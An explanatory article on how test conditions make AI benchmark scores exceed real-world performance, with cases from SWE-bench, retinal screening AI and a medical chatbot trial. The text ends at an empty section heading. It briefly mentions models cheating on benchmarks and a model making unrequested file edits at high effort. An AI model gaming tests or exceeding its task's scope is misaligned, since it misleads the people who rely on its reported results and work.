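# Benchmark scores as upper bounds: how test conditions inflate the reported performance of AI systems

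## Benchmark scores and the conditions behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers run a new model on it and publish the result, usually as the percentage of tasks the model got right, and companies use these percentages to choose between models. To run the test, somebody has to write the instructions, provide a machine, decide how long the model may work and pick a method of marking. A developer who wants to know the most a model can do has good reason to make these conditions favorable. In deployment, when people use the system for real work, they often cannot provide such favorable conditions, so the published score tends to overstate the performance they get. The size of the difference depends on which conditions change, and researchers have measured it for several of them.

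### One task, from request to grade

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. One of them is Django, a toolkit for building websites, which has a component called the Paginator that splits a long list into pages. In *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, a post on Django's public tracker, the user mlhamel complained that looping through the pages required a separate function. The user proposed a three-line addition that would let programmers loop over the Paginator directly.

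The model receives the text of a request like this one and a snapshot of the project's code from before the change. It has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to alter. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's own tests, at least one of which failed before the human developers' fix and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests check that nothing else has broken. In the copy of Django that the Linux distribution Debian publishes, a test of the new Paginator behaviour builds a Paginator from the items 1, 2 and 3 with two items to a page, loops over it, and requires first [1, 2] and then [3]. A task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

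*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same model, Qwen3-32B, on this task with identical settings. The first 93 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in) were identical. Then the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model looked in a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. In the second, it looked through a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

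### The score as a function of its conditions

It helps to write the score as $S(M, C)$, where $M$ is the model and $C$ stands for the test conditions, meaning everything about the run other than the model. If $p_i(M, C)$ is the chance that the model solves task $i$ under those conditions, then over $N$ tasks

$$S(M, C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(M, C).$$

If $S(M, C)$ is the score of model $M$ under conditions $C$, the gap between test and deployment is $S(M, C_{\text{test}}) - S(M, C_{\text{deployment}})$, in percentage points. The conditions are the inputs, the prompt, the scaffold, test-time compute, the time limit, memory, the grader and the service through which the tester reaches the model.

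Benchmark builders want clear tasks because vague ones produce noisy scores. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, with descriptions that state everything the grader checks. Users' requests don't have to meet that standard. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) also points out that coding benchmarks use popular public projects, whereas a company's programmers work with internal libraries the model has never seen and with their team's own conventions.

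The prompt is the instruction text around the task. Testers can word it carefully, while users write whatever occurs to them. The effect on scores varies. When the research organisation Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, the same model averaged between 74% and 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance.

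A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Its effect is larger. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds alone shifts results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It is less clear here whether the test or the deployed product has the advantage. A laboratory can pick the scaffold that suits its model best, but many benchmarks come with a bare one, and a deployed product may have better tools. The product may also have many extensions that take up space in the model's context, as in Microsoft's example of a dozen.

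Test-time compute is the computing power spent on producing an answer rather than on training the model. Many models have a reasoning effort setting that adjusts it by controlling how much the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists maximum effort as the standard configuration for its capability results. Customers pay for that thinking, so they may well choose a lower setting. On CursorBench, a set of coding tasks that the software company Cursor runs in its own product, Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium effort.

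Some tests also give models generous time and memory. For ProgramBench, where the model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, Anthropic kept the benchmark's usual scaffold but dropped its six-hour limit. On FrontierSWE v2, another benchmark in the same document, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, lengthened its time limits and gave some tasks more memory and processing power so that fewer runs would fail for lack of resources. This is a sensible way to measure a model, but someone waiting for the answer or paying for the machine may have to set tighter limits.

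Scores also depend on the grader. Benchmarks mostly use automatic graders, either test programs or a second language model that marks answers against a list of criteria, while users apply their own standards. Anthropic notes that on DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, changing the judge model can move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of the systems stays the same.

The last condition is the endpoint, the address through which a provider gives customers access to a model. When Epoch AI ran several openly available models through different providers, every model's scores varied by provider, partly because some providers cut answers short or returned errors. Providers may also have quantized the models, storing their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and money.

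### What "upper bound" claims

To call a benchmark score an upper bound is to say that one does not expect deployed performance to exceed it:

$$S(M, C_{\text{deployment}}) \le S(M, C_{\text{test}}).$$

A benchmark score can be expected, though not guaranteed, to be an upper bound on performance in deployment if every condition that differs between the two is more favourable in the test, and if users' work contains roughly the same mix of tasks as the benchmark. If some conditions favour the test and others favour deployment, performance in deployment could be higher or lower than the score, depending on the sizes of the effects.

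Test conditions need checking one at a time, because a choice that looks generous can lower the score. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, where any change to a file outside the task's scope counts as a failure, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. With more thinking, it solved more of the problems but also made more small edits that nobody had requested. Graders can also lower scores. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher at Anthropic fixed this and other faults and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%, so the original 42% was not an upper bound on its performance.

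Even where a benchmark score is an upper bound on performance in deployment, as expected, it doesn't show how far below that bound performance will fall. A system that scores 80% on a benchmark could score 79% in deployment, or 30%.

Leaked test questions and cheating by the model also inflate scores, but they are separate causes because they would do so even if test and deployment conditions were identical. Misreporting does not seem to be the main problem. When Epoch AI ran GPQA itself on models released between 2023 and 2025, most of its scores closely matched those the developers had published. Even an honest, reproducible score can be higher than the performance customers get.

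### One attempt and several

"The model solves 80% of the tasks" normally refers to a single attempt at each task. Researchers write this as pass@1. Two other measures appear often enough to cause confusion. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, and the attempts are independent, then

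$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and four attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%, and the chance of four successes is $0.8^4$, or 41%. The same system could therefore be reported as scoring 80%, 99.8% or 41%. The most relevant score depends on the work. A programmer who can test each proposed fix and discard the bad ones gets roughly pass@k. A company whose agent answers customers needs it to be right every time, and Anthropic recommends pass^k for that case. If a developer publishes the best of several attempts and the user gets only one, the extra attempts are another favourable condition that raises the published score above what the user can expect.

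The formulas hold for a single task, but they give badly wrong results when applied to a benchmark average, because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1, pass@4 and pass^4 of 80%, since repeating a task never changes the result. Real systems fall between this case and one where the model has an 80% chance of solving every task. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%.

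To get such figures, one runs the system $m$ times on every task and works out what share of the possible selections of $k$ runs contain a success, or contain nothing but successes. For a task with $s$ successes the two shares are

$$1-\binom{m-s}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

The benchmark's pass@k is the average of the first share over all tasks, and its pass^k is the average of the second. Results from easy and hard tasks are combined only in this last step.

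### Chance variation between runs

Results also vary when the conditions stay the same, as the two Paginator runs showed. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They tested 12 configurations, combining three models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of each token. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold scored between 21.4% and 26.4%.

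Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, scores for the same model and scaffold ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change one token, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

Chance variation of this kind is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and it shrinks when scores are averaged over more runs. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, which falls to about 0.7 for an average of five runs. Averaging does not reduce systematic inflation, so even fifty runs under generous conditions only give a precise estimate of performance under those conditions. Chance variation can also inflate reported scores if a developer runs a test repeatedly and publishes only the best result. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and ten runs, the best score will on average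 be about 2.3 points above the mean.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of variation, detecting a true difference of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each system, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes 36 (for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level). A 2-point gap between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one system is better, though a 20-point gap on a benchmark of this size is unlikely to be luck. These figures come from three openly available models on one benchmark, so they may not hold exactly elsewhere. More runs also don't make up for having too few tasks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 ten attempts at each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science and still reported a standard error of roughly 4 points, most of it due to differences between tasks.

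### Paired comparisons and field studies

One of the two kinds of evidence about gaps is the paired comparison, in which researchers run the same system on the same tasks and change one condition. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* contains a small example: on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, scores were 1.54 points higher when the machine had five times the baseline memory. Because the tasks are the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference, and with enough runs to average out chance, the remaining difference is the effect of the condition. A paired comparison can therefore show cause, but only for the condition that the researchers varied and over the range they tried. It can't show whether real users work at the more constrained end of that range. The effects from several such experiments also can't safely be added up, since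 a shortage of time may lower scores by a different amount when memory is short as well.

A field study observes the system in use, with whatever inputs and machines its users have. It can show how well the system works for them, including the effects of conditions that no tester thought to vary. It usually cannot show why the results differ from the benchmark, because the inputs, the prompt, the time limit and the standard of success may all have changed together, and often the tasks have too. There may also be no known correct answer to score against, which Anthropic lists among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems. A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of real users, recover some of the control of an experiment, but they are slow and can only compare versions that a company is willing to release.

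## Eye screening with clear and with poor images

The inputs a system gets in use can be worse than those in a benchmark. Someone describing an illness to a chatbot may leave out a symptom, and a camera in a busy clinic may produce a dark or blurred picture. The effect of poor pictures is easiest to follow in Google's detector of diabetic retinopathy, because researchers have published results from its first large test in 2016 through to routine use in India. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but early treatment can often prevent this, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to look for damage.

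### The 2016 validation

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded. For each new photograph, the network estimates the probability of referable disease. Referable disease means retinopathy of at least moderate severity, or signs of macular edema, a swelling near the centre of the retina.

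The larger of the two test sets, EyePACS-1, held 9,963 photographs from routine screening in the United States. Clinics used several kinds of camera, and only about 40% of the photographs were taken with the patient's pupils dilated, which makes it easier to get a clear picture. Eight ophthalmologists graded every photograph, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. These conditions were fairly realistic, except that the researchers left out 17 photographs for a technical reason and 1,158 more, or 11.6% of the rest, because the ophthalmologists did not judge them fully gradable, which left 8,788. The other test set, Messidor-2, came from three French hospitals and had only 3 ungradable photographs out of 1,748.

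Of the 8,788 photographs, 683 showed referable disease. The system flagged 617 of these, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a test flags, was 90.3%. It wrongly flagged 150 of the 8,105 photographs without referable disease, so its specificity, the share of healthy cases that a test clears, was 98.1%. Both measures depend on the threshold, the probability above which the system flags a photograph. At a lower threshold, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%.

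The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate, and the area beneath it equals the chance that the system gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose three healthy eyes get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two diseased eyes get 0.5 and 0.9. The diseased eye has the higher number in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.4 catches both diseased eyes but causes one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.7 avoids the false alarm but misses one diseased eye. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system gets 1. Google's system reached 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on Messidor-2.

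Gulshan and colleagues also reported a harder version of the test, which gets much less attention. They put the ungradable photographs back and asked the system to flag any photograph that was either diseased or ungradable. The AUC fell to 0.974. At the stricter threshold, the system flagged 2,310 of 9,946 photographs, compared with 767 of 8,788 before, and false alarms rose from 150 to 489. This isn't a clean comparison, because the task changed along with the photographs. Flagging an ungradable photograph now counted as correct, even if the system hadn't found disease in it.

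### Eleven clinics in Thailand

A second validation used 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable too. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) reports a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% for the system, compared with 74% and 98% for the programme's human graders.

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks. The AI system could in principle give one within ten minutes.

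Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, they regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed the nurses and watched them screen patients. A separate study, run alongside this fieldwork, examined the system's performance.

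The system rejects photographs below a certain quality, because a blur or a dark area may hide the signs of disease. According to MIT Technology Review, it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs in the Thai clinics, where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The clinics had to upload each picture for processing, and several had slow internet connections. One nurse recalled screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day. A slow connection reduces the number of patients who get a result, though it doesn't make the results less accurate.

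Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought these trips were unnecessary because they could see no disease in the photograph, and they lost time trying to retake or edit it. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers then had eye specialists review rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, so that a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

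### Patients without a result

Suppose 100 people with the disease come for screening. The system rejects photographs from 20 of them and flags 72 of the remaining 80. A report that covers only accepted photographs gives the sensitivity as 72/80, or 90%, but the system detected the disease in only 72 of the 100 patients who had it.

If the clinic refers everyone whose photograph the system rejects, 92 of the 100 diseased patients reach a specialist, so fewer go untreated than the 90% figure suggests. But the system clears 684 of the 900 healthy patients, or 76%, and the clinic refers the other 216 unnecessarily.

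In general, if the system accepts a share $a$ of the diseased patients and has sensitivity $s$ on those it accepts, then

$$\text{sensitivity over all patients} = \begin{cases} a\,s & \text{if a rejection counts as a miss,}\\ a\,s + (1-a) & \text{if a rejection counts as a referral.}\end{cases}$$

To calculate this for a real clinic, we need to know which of the rejected patients were ill, and another photograph of the same quality won't show that. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) had ophthalmologists examine the eyes of all 1,716 patients directly, with the pupils dilated. The patients came from a diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany, where staff had photographed their eyes without dilation. One of the systems tested was IDx-DR, a competitor of Google's and the first autonomous system for this disease to win approval from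 the US Food and Drug Administration. It rejected the photographs of 438 patients, and another 133 had too few photographs or none, so only two-thirds of the patients got a result.

| How patients without a result count | Invented example: sensitivity | Invented example: specificity | IDx-DR: sensitivity | IDx-DR: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 95% | 90.2% | 83.0% |
| As wrong answers | 72% | 76% | 52.7% | 56.9% |
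| As referrals | 92% | 76% | 94.2% | 56.9% |

The last row for IDx-DR follows from the study's counts. Of 313 patients with more than mild disease, 183 got a result, and the system flagged 165 of them. The other 130 got no result, and referring them all would bring the total to 295.

The scores of 90.2% and 52.7% differ by more than 37 points, although the system's answers were equally good in both calculations. The lower figure is close to the truth if the clinic sends rejected patients home without an appointment. If they all see a specialist instead, the system still misses few people but saves less work. In this study, 900 of the 1,716 patients would have needed a specialist, 571 of them only because they had no result.

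By the same counts, 42% of the patients with more than mild disease got no result, compared with 31% of the others. Age may partly explain the difference, since the patients with moderate or severe disease were older on average. Sensitivity fell much further than in the invented example mainly because a third of all patients got no result, compared with a fifth in that example. If sick and healthy patients had gone without a result at the same rate, sensitivity would have fallen to about 60%. The difference in rates accounts for the remaining drop to 52.7%.

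A system that accepts nearly every image may give wrong answers where a stricter one would give none. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a system in India that accepted 682 of 686 eyes, although a human grader considered 50 of them ungradable. Cataracts caused or accompanied the problem in 21 of those 50. The system's sensitivity for referable disease was 78.9%. Poor photographs may explain only part of the missed cases. In the German study, a second system called RetCAD scored every available photograph and had a sensitivity of 70.4% at its maker's threshold. Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity to 93.6% on the same photographs but reduced specificity from 93.9% to 69.1%.

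Reports often leave out rejected photographs. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review of screening in low- and middle-income countries in which nearly 31 studies had done so. This is a legitimate way to measure how far to trust a result once the system gives one, but it doesn't show how many of a clinic's patients will get a result.

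### Accuracy in routine use

Later studies of Google's system found that it remained accurate outside the original test. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where the system produced its results during the visit. For sight-threatening disease, it had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. Retina specialists who read the same images had a sensitivity of 84.8% and a specificity of 95.5%.

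These results are good evidence that the system works on more than a curated set of photographs, but weaker evidence about how it handles poor images. The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed. It referred 31.5% of the remaining patients, but that figure combines disease, ungradable images and low visual acuity, and the headline accuracy figures do not show how rejected patients were counted. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) describe remaining practical problems with slow internet connections, cameras and camera operators, for which they saw no validated solutions.

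The results from India show more clearly what happened to rejected photographs. Aravind Eye Hospitals, a Google partner, had used the system to screen more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites, with one photograph per patient, and had three ophthalmologists grade every photograph. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%.

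That target is narrower than the one in the 2016 headline figures. For severe disease alone, Gulshan and colleagues had found a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 98.8%, but they used a threshold meant to limit false alarms. The higher sensitivity in India therefore may not mean that the system had improved. For moderate or worse disease, Brant and colleagues list an earlier prospective study at two Indian sites, in which sensitivity ranged from 88.9% to 93.0%, close to the 90.3% of the original test. These results show little sign of a drop in performance between test and use on photographs that the system accepts.

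The system still rejected 20.9% of the photographs in the Indian sample, about the same share as in the Thai clinics, while the ophthalmologists found 13.1% ungradable. It rejected more photographs (947) than it graded as showing moderate or worse retinopathy (674). The rejection rate was 32.5% for photographs of people over 60 and 14.9% for those of younger people.

The procedure around the system differed from that in the early Thai clinics. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if all of them failed, they dilated the patient's pupils and tried again. Some of the rejected photographs in the sample may therefore have come from patients who got a result on a later attempt. Anyone whose eye remained ungradable received a referral, as did anyone with moderate disease. As a result, all 146 patients in the sample with severe or proliferative retinopathy went on to a specialist,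 including four whom the system had wrongly graded as moderate.

Rejections therefore counted towards the referral figure but not towards the 97.0%. If those four patients were the only errors, a sensitivity of 97.0% implies that the system graded about 133 of the 146 and rejected the photographs of the other 13 or so. Counting these patients as undetected would lower its sensitivity to about 88%. Most of them were probably not hard to diagnose, since the ophthalmologists graded the same photographs.

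The rejection rate depends partly on the chosen quality threshold. Brant and colleagues explain that the threshold was set high to protect diagnostic accuracy, and that each institution could in principle adjust it. A lower threshold would give more patients a same-day answer and spare some of them a trip to a specialist, but the additional answers would be based on worse photographs, for which the published accuracy figures may not hold.

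## Medical chatbots tested alone and with the public

A screening system can reject a photograph that is too blurred to read, but a chatbot has no such check on a message that leaves out an important symptom. Its answer may sound as confident as it would have with all the facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. Their randomised trial, run from August to October 2024, compared language models given a full description of an illness with members of the public consulting the same models.

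### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about medical problems that arise in everyday life, from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. They revised each one until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the accepted conditions. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what was relevant, as a patient would.

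The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each received up to two scenarios and imagined themselves in the patient's place. They had to choose a level of care and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one accepted condition.

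To score the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and asked the same two questions. On average, the models named an accepted condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named an accepted condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in no more than 44.2%. The gap is at least 60 percentage points for conditions and 12 for level of care.

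The control group did as well as the chatbot users at judging the level of care needed and better at identifying conditions. It named an accepted condition in 47.0% of cases, according to a passage of the study quoted in VentureBeat's *Just add humans*. Its odds of doing so (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. VentureBeat reported this as "76% more likely", but the 76% refers to odds, and the control group was about 40% more likely to succeed.

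The scoring may account for some of the 60-point gap. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may well have listed more, which would have given it more chances of a match. For level of care, both participants and models had to pick one of five options, so the models had no such advantage.

### One headache and two replies

In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out with friends, and it hurts him to look down. He also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams, but these details are irrelevant to the diagnosis. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding into the space between the brain and the tissues that cover it) and needs emergency care.

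The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the messages two participants sent GPT-4o about this case. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. The other reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", along with a stiff neck and trouble with light. GPT-4o gave meningitis or a brain haemorrhage as possible causes and advised going to the emergency room or calling an ambulance.

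The participant who got the dangerous advice had not mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a fact that a model given the whole scenario would have had. But the omission doesn't fully account for the bad advice. Both participants had reported neck stiffness and light sensitivity, which GPT-4o listed among the warning signs in its reply to the other participant. It also recommended rest to the first participant without asking how the headache had started. Anyone who followed that advice would have chosen self-care, the lowest of the five levels, for a potentially fatal condition.

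### Where the information was lost

The researchers also checked how often the models named an accepted condition at some point in the conversation. This separates the part of the gap that arose because the model never named one from the part that arose because the participant didn't use one the model had named.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named an accepted condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
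| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, the score fell by about 26 points from when the models were given the full scenario to when they talked with participants, and by at least another 34 points from the conversation to the participant's answer. More than half of the loss therefore happened after the model had named an accepted condition. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation were about 6 points either way, so the ranking there could be due to chance.

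To find out why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Programmers also leave information out of their requests to coding agents, but they usually know more about their code than patients know about their illness.

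The models also misread what participants told them. In two conversations, they focused on a single term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In two more, they started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. One participant got an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

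Participants often failed to use correct suggestions because these came mixed with wrong ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the accepted list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on it. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. One participant explained their choice by saying how confident the AI had seemed, but another, whose scenario described renal colic (the pain of a kidney stone), steered Llama 3 away from an early mistake and got a correct conclusion.

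### Exam questions and simulated patients

Recruiting more than a thousand people is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests to see whether they could predict how a chatbot would do with the public.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for humans. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with participants' scores, so they didn't predict which scenarios participants would find difficult. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence, because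 some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus, ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), and chance could have hidden a moderate correlation.

The other test replaced the participants with a language model. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and let it consult each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named an accepted condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. The simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care.

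Simulated patients were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real participants scored only 2 to 3.3 points higher for level of care, depending on the chatbot, and no higher for conditions. Their results also varied much less than those of real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

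Simulated users have similar faults outside medicine. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop while a language model plays the customer. They kept the agent, the 165 tasks and the automatic grader, but had 451 people play the customers, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users from 0 to 100, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

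Simulated users don't always inflate the score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shop tasks. Simulation overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones, so a score obtained with simulated users is not a safe upper bound for every kind of task. Some comparisons have been more favorable to simulation. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues that found similar trends in participants and their simulated twins.

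### Newer models, real symptoms and better interviews

The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, so its percentages don't measure how well today's chatbots perform. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the version in the study and that its current models are much better at health questions. But when the old models had the full scenario, they named an accepted condition in about 95% of cases, so better medical knowledge could add at most about 5 points to that score. A large improvement for users would have to come from better conversations. Conversations may be improving, since current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version, according to OpenAI.

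Medical judgement had more room to improve in choosing the level of care, and at least one newer product still had trouble with this. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergency cases it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that people normally use the product differently and add context through follow-up questions. This is a fair objection to a test without users, although the Oxford trial shows that information can also get lost in a conversation.

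Another objection is that the participants were acting. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. It is hard to say whether this would improve or worsen the results. Real patients can answer any question about where it hurts and have a stronger motive to get the answer right than volunteers paid £2.25, but they may also be frightened or in too much pain to write clearly.

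*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot diagnoses people with real symptoms more accurately when it interviews them first. The Google researchers used the Fitbit app to randomly assign 13,917 people to five versions of a chatbot with different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, some with standard questions from medical training and some with questions the model chose itself. All four were significantly more accurate than the user-led version, by about 28% on average. Their lists of five possible diagnoses included the one the user had received from a clinician in 72% to 78% of cases.

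This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of what users would otherwise leave out. It doesn't show that users make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. The closest figures in the Oxford trial are the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model named an accepted condition, not the 34.5% of final answers that did. The accuracy figures also cover only the roughly 9% of people who reported a diagnosis, some of whom may have reported it wrongly.

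Two other trials from 2026 gave a language model to people with medical training, who should be better at judging its suggestions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases, and those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The benefit was less clear with real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a model's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

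## Coding agents given detailed and everyday requests

Programmers who ask a coding agent for help often leave out facts it needs, much as the participants in the medical trial did. On SWE-bench, the agent gets fuller descriptions because the tasks come from reports people wrote for other programmers.

### From GitHub issue to benchmark task

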